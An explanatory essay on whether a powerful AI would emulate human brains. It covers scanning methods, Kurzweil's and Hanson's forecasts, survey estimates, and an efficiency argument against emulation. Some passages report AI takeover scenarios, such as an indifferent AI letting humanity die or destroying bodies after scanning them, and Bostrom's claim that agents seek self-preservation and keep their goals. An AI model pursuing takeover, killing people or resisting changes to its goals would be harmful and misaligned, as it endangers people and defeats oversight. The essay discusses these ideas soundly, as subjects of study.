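# Would a powerful AI bother to emulate a human brain?

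## What emulating a brain involves and why an AI might want to

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software, which nobody has yet done with a human brain. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, and a computer would then run a model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the aim as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain, with a real or virtual body attached. An upload is a person who continues, or has been copied, in this form.

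Some futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, have expected advanced AI to bring about uploading. Others doubt that a capable AI would have any use for it. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an early discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, presented the hypothesis that superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) is plausible, but that emulations "would most likely become obsolete before they were even possible". The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether an emulation is an efficient means to anything an AI wants. The second is whether emulation might require so few of a very powerful AI's resources that it happens anyway. A person can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

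The answers affect how many people will exist in the future. If an emulated person has experiences, their life can go well or badly, and software is easy to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that the population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries, until they vastly outnumber humans. Economic pressure might also lead their owners to constantly erase older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, so that enormous numbers of lives would be very short. These claims cover digital minds of any design, and emulations may be far more expensive than most because they have to reproduce a biological brain. In Mogensen, Saad and Butlin's version of the argument, the population explosion follows if someone has an incentive to create conscious systems and there is no opposing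 pressure, but whether an AI would have that incentive is disputed.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting for their estimates. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. They also expected the first digital minds to be ordinary machine-learning systems. The median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together would have the same capacity for welfare as a billion humans. For that question, however, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be built by machine learning before the end of 2040, so the estimate is weak evidence about uploads. They also warn that they probably recruited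 too many people who already thought the subject important.

### The scan and the rules

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides the work into two largely separate problems. The first is scanning, which means reading out the state of one brain: which neurons connect to which, through what kinds of synapse (the junctions between neurons), and how strongly. The memo compares this to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. The second, which it calls functionalization, is learning the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. Emulating a particular brain requires both, because a scan can't be run without the rules, and the rules alone don't specify whose brain to run.

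*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains how a brain is scanned. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes, to produce a map of the neurons and their connections called a connectome. Electron microscopes show little of the brain's chemistry, so even a complete wiring diagram may lack the receptor types that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Newer methods that swell the tissue and label its proteins can supply some of this missing information. Because scanning destroys the brain, technicians cannot scan it again if they later find that they missed a molecule that mattered.

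The rules get harder to work out as the timescale gets longer. For decades, biophysicists have had good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses also strengthen and weaken, some for seconds and some for hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new ones and prunes old ones. These slower changes depend on gene expression and protein synthesis, which existing models mostly leave out. According to the memo, an emulation with only the fast rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory. If the slow rules were included but slightly wrong, the emulation would probably drift away from the original person, much as long-term drug use alters mood, learning and personality. This is an inference from pharmacology, since nobody has an emulation to test.

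To work out the slow rules, researchers would need a great many records of how neurons of each type and state change after particular inputs. Scanning can't provide these records, because it destroys the tissue and so captures each synapse only once. The memo discusses getting them by growing neurons in dishes or simulating synapses molecule by molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues put more weight on recording activity in living animals, which modellers need to set a model's parameters and to check the finished model.

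Every new person needs a new scan, but the rules plausibly need to be worked out mostly once, if the memo is right that most of what distinguishes one person from another lies in the wiring. Nearly all the research would then go into the first upload, and the thousandth would need only its own scanning and running. An AI deciding whether to emulate someone would therefore face much more work if it had to discover the rules for that purpose than if they were already known.

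It is still unclear how much detail an emulation needs. On the companion site, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same researchers say that a model must at least cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron as a simple spiking unit or in more detail, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate emulation but may not be accurate. Glial cells, hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules may also matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle whether they do.

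### A diarist and two models of her

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means that works, from emulation, which matches them because the same internal causes produce them. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a diary. Suppose a woman has kept a diary all her life, and a model trained on it picks up her style and opinions well enough to write a convincing entry for tomorrow. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain, so if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of her brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

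The diary model is a surrogate model, which predicts or imitates a person without copying the workings of the brain. It takes fewer resources than an emulation but isn't necessarily worse for the purpose. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles. Similarly, an AI that wants to know how the diarist will vote may not need to reproduce her childhood memories.

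The distinction between an emulation and a surrogate is not always clear. Engineers could train a small neural network on the output of a running emulation, a process called distillation. The network would be a surrogate, but making it would require running the emulation first. The memo offers a guess that such a network could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's responses at tolerable cost, but expresses much less confidence that it could follow the person's beliefs and memories over years. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic because they will pool data from many brains. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the possibility of even cruder results that are humanlike in some tasks and alien in other respects. A generic brain model might conceivably have experiences, but it would not be an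 upload of any particular person.

### Scanning, storing, running once, running in bulk

"Emulating people" can mean four things. An AI could scan the diarist's brain, which would take months of physical work with a very large number of microscopes and would destroy the brain. It could store the scan without knowing any of the rules that neurons follow, and this would take a few petabytes once software had reduced the images to a wiring diagram. It could run her once, for an hour or a year, which would require those rules and, on present estimates, more than ten thousand AI chips. Or it could run many copies of her, or run her along with billions of other people, and each emulation would need that much computing again.

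An AI's reasons for storing brain scans, running a single emulation, or running many differ as much as the resources each requires. An AI that expected to destroy human bodies during some other project might scan the people and store the scans, without ever running them, if it saw a small chance that the information would matter later. A single run could answer a particular question or keep a promise. Running people in bulk makes sense only if each additional run provides something the AI couldn't get with fewer resources, or if the AI values the existence of such people.

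Scanning a brain and running the scan also differ in how much is morally at stake. A scan that nobody runs presumably feels nothing, so the vast populations that Shulman and Bostrom describe would come almost entirely from running large numbers of minds. Scanning may still amount to killing someone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates, counts uploading someone without consent as a death if the person would object to it on reflection.

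### What an AI might want

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing tax returns. People don't generally long to do this, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

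Bostrom defends two theses about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi forever. If that is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence that it will value human minds, or even find them interesting. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals.

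Bostrom names five instrumental goals. An agent with a goal for the future has reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. It also has reason to keep its present final goals, because a later self with different goals would stop working for them. For software that can copy itself and change bodies, Bostrom thinks keeping those goals may matter more than the survival of any one copy. Better thinking helps an agent choose well, but information that could never change a decision has no instrumental value, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Better technology lets the agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, but it must weigh that gain against what it takes to develop the technology and learn to use it. Finally, resources, including computing power, are useful for almost any project.

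Emulating humans is not among the five. An AI pursuing them could have reason to do it only as a means to one of them, or as a use for the resources it gains. Bostrom mentions simulated lives and civilisations among the possible uses of extra computing power, alongside running the AI's own mind faster and for longer, but he doesn't predict that an AI would choose them. In a footnote he also lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It may foresee no use for the technology, or judge that developing it would take too many resources for the expected benefit. One of its final values or an earlier commitment may forbid it, or the technology may threaten the AI's own stability. The doubt about emulation's usefulness rests mainly on the first two reasons.

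Another of Bostrom's footnotes suggests the opposite. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, could keep acquiring resources without limit to recheck the count, because even a tiny gain in certainty is better than none. By the same logic, a trivial use for human emulations could be reason enough to run them. Bostrom's condition is that no other action promises more, and the AI cannot use the hardware running the diarist for anything else. So even if emulation takes few resources, whether the AI would bother depends largely on what else it could do with the machines. Bostrom cautions that convergence lets us predict that agents will pursue these five goals, but not which particular actions they will take to reach them.

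### Indifferent, slightly caring and obedient AIs

An AI that is indifferent to humans, and that no outside party rewards for preserving them, would have reason to emulate a brain only if doing so served some other goal well enough to justify the resources. Redwood Research expects that such an AI, once it held effectively all power, would let everyone die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. It might still scan some people first if it wanted the information.

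An AI that cares even slightly about humans would be much more likely to emulate their brains. Redwood Research argues that keeping people alive would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources that even a faint preference could be enough, and that keeping them only as uploads would take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this kind of hope in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will acquire such a preference, and they think most versions of it would turn out badly. In one of their illustrations, the AI digitises everyone's brain to save matter and leaves the uploads alone in a simulated environment, where the first to master it become permanent dictators. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly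 and how much that would benefit people, but neither treats uploading as a strange result of such caring.

If an AI does what people ask, the motive for emulating a brain has to come from them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists want emulations in order to understand perception and memory, and that clinicians want to test treatments on them. A dying person might want to go on living as one. Such an AI could therefore emulate a brain because someone asked it to, even if emulation is a very inefficient way to do cognitive work. Much would depend on how the AI interprets a request. A historian who asks for an accurate re-creation of a medieval town may not want its inhabitants to be conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building an AI that reliably "does what we mean" is possible in principle but far beyond current training methods.

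### The evidence

The evidence about what such AIs would do is all indirect, because nobody has observed a superintelligence deciding whether to emulate a human, and the AI systems people can observe have never had the option. Engineers' estimates of what it costs to scan and run a brain help show whether emulations could compete as labour, but not what an AI would value. Experiments on worms, flies and mice show how well a wiring diagram predicts an animal's behaviour. AI systems already in use show how well software can model people without brain data. Surveys record the expectations of informed people, who often came to the subject because they already took it seriously. Published scenarios and philosophical arguments work out what an AI with given goals would do, but their conclusions depend heavily on which goals the writer assumes, and Redwood Research calls its own topic "very speculative".

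## Upload forecasts from Moravec to Kurzweil, and what surveyed scientists expect

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known early description of uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In it, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. The surgeon measures the activity of a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch briefly to the program and reports whether anything feels different. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

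Moravec's *Mind Children* is mostly about robots, the children of the title. He expected intelligent machines to outdo the people who built them, and he offered uploading as a way for people to keep up. He scaled up from the computing a robot needs to match the retina and estimated that ten trillion calculations per second would match the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. His estimate is for matching a brain's performance. Copying a particular brain could take far more computing, and Ray Kurzweil later gave separate figures for the two.

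### Kurzweil's plan in 2005

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeated Moravec's warning that people who keep their biology will remain "second-class robots", and he gave dates for uploading. He expected engineers to have nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, by the late 2020s. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan a living brain from the inside without harming it.

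Researchers would use those recordings to work out how the brain works. Kurzweil thought they could in theory copy a brain without understanding it, but would probably fail in practice because they wouldn't know which details to copy. A memory might depend on the positions of some molecules in a synapse but not others. Researchers would demonstrate their understanding by building a simulation of human intelligence that passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He predicted this for 2029. Uploads of particular people would follow by the end of the 2030s, a projection he called conservative.

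Kurzweil estimated that human-level performance would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second and 10¹³ bits of memory. He allowed 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 10¹⁸ bits for an upload, a thousand times the speed and a hundred thousand times the memory. By his count the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so the smaller memory has less than one bit per connection, too little to record even whether each is strong or weak. That doesn't matter for a machine meant only to see, talk and plan as well as a person, but it rules out copying a particular person. The larger memory allows about ten thousand bits per connection. Kurzweil suspected this was too generous, since engineers could probably use standard parts for jobs such as processing signals from the eyes and keep the fine detail for the regions responsible for someone's personality and skills.

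Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy the larger amount of computing, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, by the early 2030s, but he was not consistent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs how he reached his dates, cites another page of the book that gives 10¹⁷ for the same price and period, a hundredth as many.

Kurzweil also proposed checking whether an upload had worked with a "Jane Smith" Turing test, in which a judge would try to distinguish the upload from the original Jane Smith. He applied the same standard to the worry that Jane's brain would change while the nanobots were still recording it. He argued that we recognise friends after weeks apart, so changes over a few seconds or minutes wouldn't matter. The test's weakness is that it measures only behaviour. A good surrogate model of Jane, trained on her letters and recordings, might pass a short version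 without any information about her brain.

Kurzweil cared more about gradual uploading than about a sudden scan. He expected people to add computing to their brains a little at a time, first for memory and the senses, then for skills and reasoning, until the biological part hardly mattered. He wrote that "we will have effectively uploaded ourselves" without noticing the transfer. This isn't whole-brain emulation, because nobody would build a model of the complete brain, and most of the enlarged mind would be new machinery.

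### What he changed in 2024

Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his two most famous predictions, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He defines the Singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. Other futurists use the word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Nautilus' review of the book, also notes this difference.

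Kurzweil did change his dates for working inside the brain. He now expects nanobots to copy a living person's memories and personality in the early 2040s, according to a list of highlights from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* on the longevity website Live Forever Club. He also lowered his estimate of the computing speed needed for human-level performance to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a figure he had defended in a 1993 debate with his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

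| Forecast | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Nanobots at work in human brains | 2020s | 2030s |
| Calculations per second for human-level performance | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Copy of a particular person | end of the 2030s | early 2040s |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

He now expects the nanobots about ten years later than he first did, but the uploads that depend on them only a few years later. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, called even the new date for nanobots premature in Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*. Linden pointed out that a nanobot in the brain would need a power source and would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and move through tiny gaps between brain cells without damaging the proteins and sugars there.

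### People want the uploads, and AI provides them

In these books, the desire for uploads comes from humans, who want to go on living, keep pace with machines, or get someone back. Kurzweil wants his father back. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him at length explaining how an AI will send nanobots to the grave to collect DNA, and into his own head and the heads of others who knew his father to collect their memories. From this, he says, the AI will write a program that behaves as his father did and can hold a conversation. Kurzweil mentions nothing that the AI gets in return for this work.

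Kurzweil has already tried a modest version of this. His father Fredric, a musician, left letters, essays and compositions. Kushner's *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents* describes how Kurzweil fed them into a language-model project that his team had built at Google, so that he could type questions to what he calls his "Dad Bot". When asked what he loved most about music, the bot replied, "The connection to human feelings". Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist who never knew her grandfather, made the project the subject of a graphic memoir (Michigan Public, 2023). The bot is a surrogate model made from documents, as a model of a diarist would be. Kurzweil said using it was "a little bit like talking to him", aKurzweil remark that PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes with some scorn. A better surrogate might satisfy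 a grieving son without anyone emulating a brain, but it would not help a person who wanted to survive.

Whether a person would survive being uploaded is disputed. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the copy. This creates a second conscious being, DigiDave, alongside the original, BioDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is someone new. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave would turn him into Dave. By this argument, a destructive scan kills Dave and then creates a digital twin. One reply is that a person survives as whatever most closely continues them, so DigiDave is Dave only when there is no BioDave. Critics object that this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks an accurate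 upload would be conscious, leans towards the view that people can survive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it.

His answer affects how much demand there would be for uploading. Someone who thinks uploading is death has no selfish reason to ask an AI for it, but the bereaved may still want an AI to re-create someone they lost. Kurzweil wants this for his father, though he concedes that one could argue, philosophically, that the re-creation would not be his father.

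In the 2010 article from which *Mind Uploading* is an excerpt, Chalmers also suggests that a later superintelligence might reconstruct people who died before anyone could scan them, using records such as medical scans, genetic material, video, writings and the testimony of others. He thinks that even limited records might be enough to reconstruct much of a person, because human brains have so much structure in common. But the records would leave gaps, as with the model trained on a diary, and even a superintelligence can't recover evidence that no longer exists. Chalmers jokes that his own strategy is to write about uploading, so that our successors might reconstruct him if only to prove him wrong. He thereby gives the successors a motive of their own, while Kurzweil never gives one to the AI that is to rebuild his father.

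### Hanson's economy of copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different source of demand. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which developed ideas he had published in the 1990s, employers want emulations, or "ems", as workers. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make ems before they can build purpose-built AI that can do most human jobs.

Hanson had two reasons to expect brain emulation before human-level AI. First, emulating a brain might not require anyone to understand thought. A programmer can run old software on a new computer by writing an emulator for the old machine, without knowing how the software works. Hanson argued that engineers with good scans, good models of each type of brain cell and enough computing power could likewise run a mind they didn't understand. Second, AI seemed to be progressing slowly. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own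 specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was five to ten per cent of the way, which suggested that the rest would take centuries.

Much of the book follows from the ease of copying software. If one excellent lawyer agrees to a scan, her employer can run ten thousand copies of her. Competition among copies drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of the hardware, and most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. The economy doubles every month or so. Humans can't compete for jobs, so they live on investments if they have any. Hanson guesses that the period might last only a year or two, although it would feel very long to ems running at a thousand times human speed.

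Employers would have a real economic reason to run many copies of people's brains, but only if nothing cheaper could do the work. If purpose-built AI can do a lawyer's work for less than it costs to run a copy of her brain, her employer has no use for the copy. Kurzweil expected AI first and uploads about ten years later, so nobody in his scenario needs an upload to do a job.

### Stross on what people want from machines

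In his 2011 essay *Three Arguments Against the Singularity*, Charles Stross, a science-fiction writer whose novels often feature uploads, first argues that there is little reason to build a machine with a humanlike mind. He says people want machines that understand language, take hints and do what they are told, rather than ones that sleep for a third of the day, get bored or have plans of their own. His argument is about human-level AI in general, but it applies more strongly to an emulation, which would have all the moods and ambitions of the person it copied.

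In his second argument, he granted that uploading is not obviously impossible. He predicted that it would cause a religious and moral conflict worse than the one over abortion, since a working upload would contradict the doctrine of an immortal soul. His third argument is about whether we already live in a simulation, which he considered impossible to test.

Hanson's scenario partly answers the argument about demand. Employers tolerate moods and ambitions in human staff because they have no alternative, and they could select ems for diligence. That answer no longer holds once an alternative exists. A better reply is that some people would want emulation for their own survival rather than as a tool. A dying woman who asks for an upload wants her own mind, laziness included. Stross's argument therefore counts heavily against using emulations as workers, but hardly at all against emulating people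 who request it.

Hanson's scenario needs only a few hundred willing people, so religious opposition would not affect his result even if most of the world refused. Chalmers expects opposition to fade. He thinks that if people gradually replaced parts of their brains with computer circuits and kept behaving normally, few of their friends and relatives would seriously believe they had stopped being conscious.

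### How the forecasts have fared

Computers became fast enough more or less on time. Supercomputers passed Moravec's ten trillion calculations per second well before 2010. Frontier, the fastest in the world in 2023, performed about 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundred times what Kurzweil estimated in his 2005 book for human-level performance and a tenth of what he estimated for an upload. But he was too optimistic about the rate of improvement. In 2005 he expected computing power to grow at least a millionfold within twenty years, which means doubling every year. In his 2024 book he puts the gain per dollar since 2005 at about 11,200-fold and the doubling time at about sixteen months, which would give about 33,000-fold over twenty years.

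The neuroscience is much further behind. According to the summary of Kurzweil's 2005 talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, he expected scientists to have worked out how the human brain functions by the 2020s, and expected nanobots to be running people's consciousness by then. As of late 2026, neither is close. Nautilus criticizes Kurzweil for treating technological progress as a straight line when its history is full of dead ends. The criticism is fair for brain scanning but less so for computing, where the long-run trend has been steady.

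Kurzweil's date for the Turing test looks good, and possibly too cautious. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, he kept to 2029 but thought a machine would probably pass sooner. He was wrong about how machines would get there. He had expected researchers to scan the brain, extract its principles and build them into software. Instead, engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, and the resulting AI now outperforms experts at many tasks, although nobody has emulated a human brain.

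In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains the progress of AI without giving brain scanning any role. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early one-layer neural network called the Perceptron, which could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tried it, and for decades afterwards networks with many layers needed too much computing and data to be practical. Kurzweil attributes the recent surge in AI to those extra layers and to the hardware that made them practical. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

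Kurzweil could claim that his prediction was partly right, since neural networks take their basic idea from neurons. In an interview in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he described his own projects at Google as "crude simulations of the neocortex", the outer part of the brain that does much of our reasoning. But a loose resemblance is far less than he predicted, and it provides almost none of the knowledge an emulation requires.

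This failed prediction affects how likely an AI is to emulate anyone. Kurzweil expected scientists to work out the brain's rules in order to build AI, so a helpful AI would only have had to scan people and run them. AI has arrived while many of those rules are still unknown, so an AI that wanted to upload someone would have to do the neuroscience first, or wait for others to do it for medical reasons. Hanson's predicted order of arrival has failed more completely, because employers now have AI, the substitute he assumed they would lack.

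### What neuroscientists and doctors think is possible

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he often met colleagues who thought understanding the brain in detail would take a century or more, and he attributed this to their habit of projecting progress in a straight line. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024, suggests that many still think on that timescale. This survey and a later one of doctors measured what people think is feasible, not what an AI would choose to do.

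Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 33 neuroscientists who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 who had presented work at a large computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked them to suppose that technicians had successfully preserved an animal's brain with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers formed two clusters, one around 75% and another around 10%.

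The researchers asked separately about emulating a brain, which is much harder than decoding one memory. Their definition, like that of Zanichelli and colleagues, required an emulation to match the brain's internal causes as well as its behaviour. The median probability that an emulation could in theory be made from a preserved brain, with recordings of activity only from other members of the species, was 40%. It rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells while it was alive. Respondents apparently suspect that a scan leaves out something about the individual. If they are right, an AI that stored scans of people now would be less likely to be able to emulate them later.

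They also estimated when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human, giving for each the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would have happened. The medians were as follows.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

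The typical respondent expects the first emulated worm at about the time of Kurzweil's Singularity, and the first emulated human some eighty years after his date for copying a person. The human dates are rough, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether to allow for AI doing the research, so two people who agreed about the brain could give very different years if one assumed neuroscience would continue at its present pace and the other assumed a superintelligence would take it over. Only about 10% of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

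These numbers have several limitations. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory specialists replied, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should have attracted fewer people who were already keen on uploading. The memory specialists were less hopeful than the others about decoding memories (30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preserving the dying, and Zeleznikow-Johnston publicly argues for it. The published wording does not look slanted, though it asks people to assume that the preservation went perfectly.

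The same three researchers, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, then put similar questions to 334 American doctors in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They described an elderly patient whom technicians preserve within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with the brain intact down to its synapses. They asked how probable it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that reviving the patient might be possible even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%. When asked whether preservation could plausibly allow some form of revival, 28% of the doctors said it was plausible and 47% said it was implausible.

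Revival here could mean either repairing the body or running an upload, and few doctors study how brains store memories, so the doctors' figure is weaker evidence about emulation than the neuroscientists'. Their answers are more useful on Stross's prediction of a moral conflict, because doctors would be among the first to receive requests for preservation. About 58% agreed that helping a frightened, terminally ill patient to arrange preservation could be part of compassionate care, and 20% disagreed. When asked about their personal feelings, 49% were comfortable with patients choosing it and 30% were uncomfortable. But these questions were about storing a brain, and running one as software might provoke much stronger objections.

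## The argument that emulation is a poor means to most ends

Copying human brains is not among the instrumental goals Bostrom expects most capable agents to share, so an AI with no final goals about humans would need a specific use for an emulation. People who doubt AIs will bother argue that such uses are rare, because something else can nearly always do the same job with fewer resources.

We can write this as a test. Let V be how far an option advances the AI's final goals, and let C be how far the same resources would have advanced them in their best other use. The AI has reason to emulate a brain only if

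V(emulation) − C(emulation) > V(s) − C(s)

for every substitute s, meaning any other way of getting the service. Going without the service also counts as a substitute, with V and C both zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people often forget that an AI could find substitutes for humans. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the online supplement to their book, discusses the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber's belief that an AI that liked making things simple would end up loving humans, because humans are such good simplifiers. They reply by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, and humans make a lot of wheels, but the AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if its odd notion of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical human than to look after everybody else.

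They also compare this AI to egg farmers. Keeping hens is the most efficient way anyone has to produce eggs, so hens pass the test, but farmers bred them to lay faster and keep them in whatever conditions produce the cheapest eggs. An AI that could get some service only from a human mind would have a similar reason to run only the useful parts of that mind, and to alter them.

### A paperclip maker and an engineer

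Bostrom's best-known example of an AI with an alien goal is one that tries only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose this AI needs a better factory layout. It could emulate an outstanding production engineer, or it could write a program that only designs layouts. Because the AI values only paperclips, it measures both V and C in paperclips. C is the number of paperclips it could have made with the materials and electricity that each option uses. The figures below are invented.

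| Option | Paperclips gained | Paperclips forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate the engineer | 1,010,000 | 50,000 | 960,000 |
| Write a layout program | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Keep the old layout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The emulated engineer finds the best layout, and she would be well worth running if there were no program. But the AI chooses the program, because her layout yields only 10,000 more paperclips than the program's, and running her loses 49,000 more than running the program does. If her layout yielded 50,000 more, the AI would emulate her.

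The AI has no spare machines on which to run the engineer without this loss, because it can always turn more metal and electricity into paperclips. Another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi forever, would lose even more directly, because any chip running the engineer could be calculating digits instead.

To apply this argument to real emulations, we need reason to think that they would use far more resources than purpose-built AI without doing much better work.

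### Why a brain is a poor design to copy

*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives some of those grounds in a reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts of power, roughly what all of humanity uses, while a brain needs about ten watts. He concluded that computers would take about 120 years to catch up. Sandberg's main objection is that a machine need not do a mental task the way a brain does.

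His example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The computer stores each item compactly and moves it directly, while the person spends seconds representing each item in the activity of many neurons and then acting on it. An emulation of the person would have to simulate that whole hour, neuron by neuron, to produce the same sorted list.

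Engineers can reduce the computation an emulation needs by simplifying its neurons. A standard detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate one millisecond, while a simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Sandberg thinks that special-purpose chips could reduce the energy needed by another factor of ten to a hundred. Purpose-built AI can use such chips too, and it doesn't have to simulate neurons at all. The savings from that could be far larger, but Sandberg says nobody can estimate them until we understand intelligence.

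The brain had to evolve as living tissue, inside a body that grows itself, and run on the energy the body could spare. By the estimates Sandberg cites, neurons and glia use 38% of the brain's energy to maintain their resting voltage. If neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the brain normally gets, so only about 1% of them can fire at once. A computer designer doesn't have to work within these limits. Much of the brain's activity also goes to running a body. An AI that emulated the engineer would have to simulate the parts of her brain that control breathing and balance, or work out which of them it could remove without harming the parts she uses to design factories.

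Learning is another weakness of emulation. A synapse changes in response to the signals that reach it, but a computer can adjust an artificial network using calculations that draw on the whole network. Backpropagation, the method behind most modern AI, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all accordingly. Sandberg allows that brains may do something similar indirectly. But an emulation has to keep the brain's learning rules, since changing them would make it a less accurate copy, while engineers can give a purpose-built AI any better method they find. He mentions a program that learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes, years faster than a child. It needed 1.6 billion snippets of text, far more than any child hears, so it learned faster but did not learn more from each example.

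The brain uses energy very efficiently. Sandberg calculates that a computer at body temperature that simulated every synapse with the detailed model would use power within about a factor of twenty of the brain's 20 watts, even if it used the least energy that physics allows. Copying a brain into software therefore loses its greatest strength, its efficient hardware, and keeps its slow and roundabout way of handling information. This removes any reason to assume that a purpose-built AI must use as many resources as a brain does, though it doesn't prove that the AI will beat a brain at every task.

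### Labour, advice, trade and company

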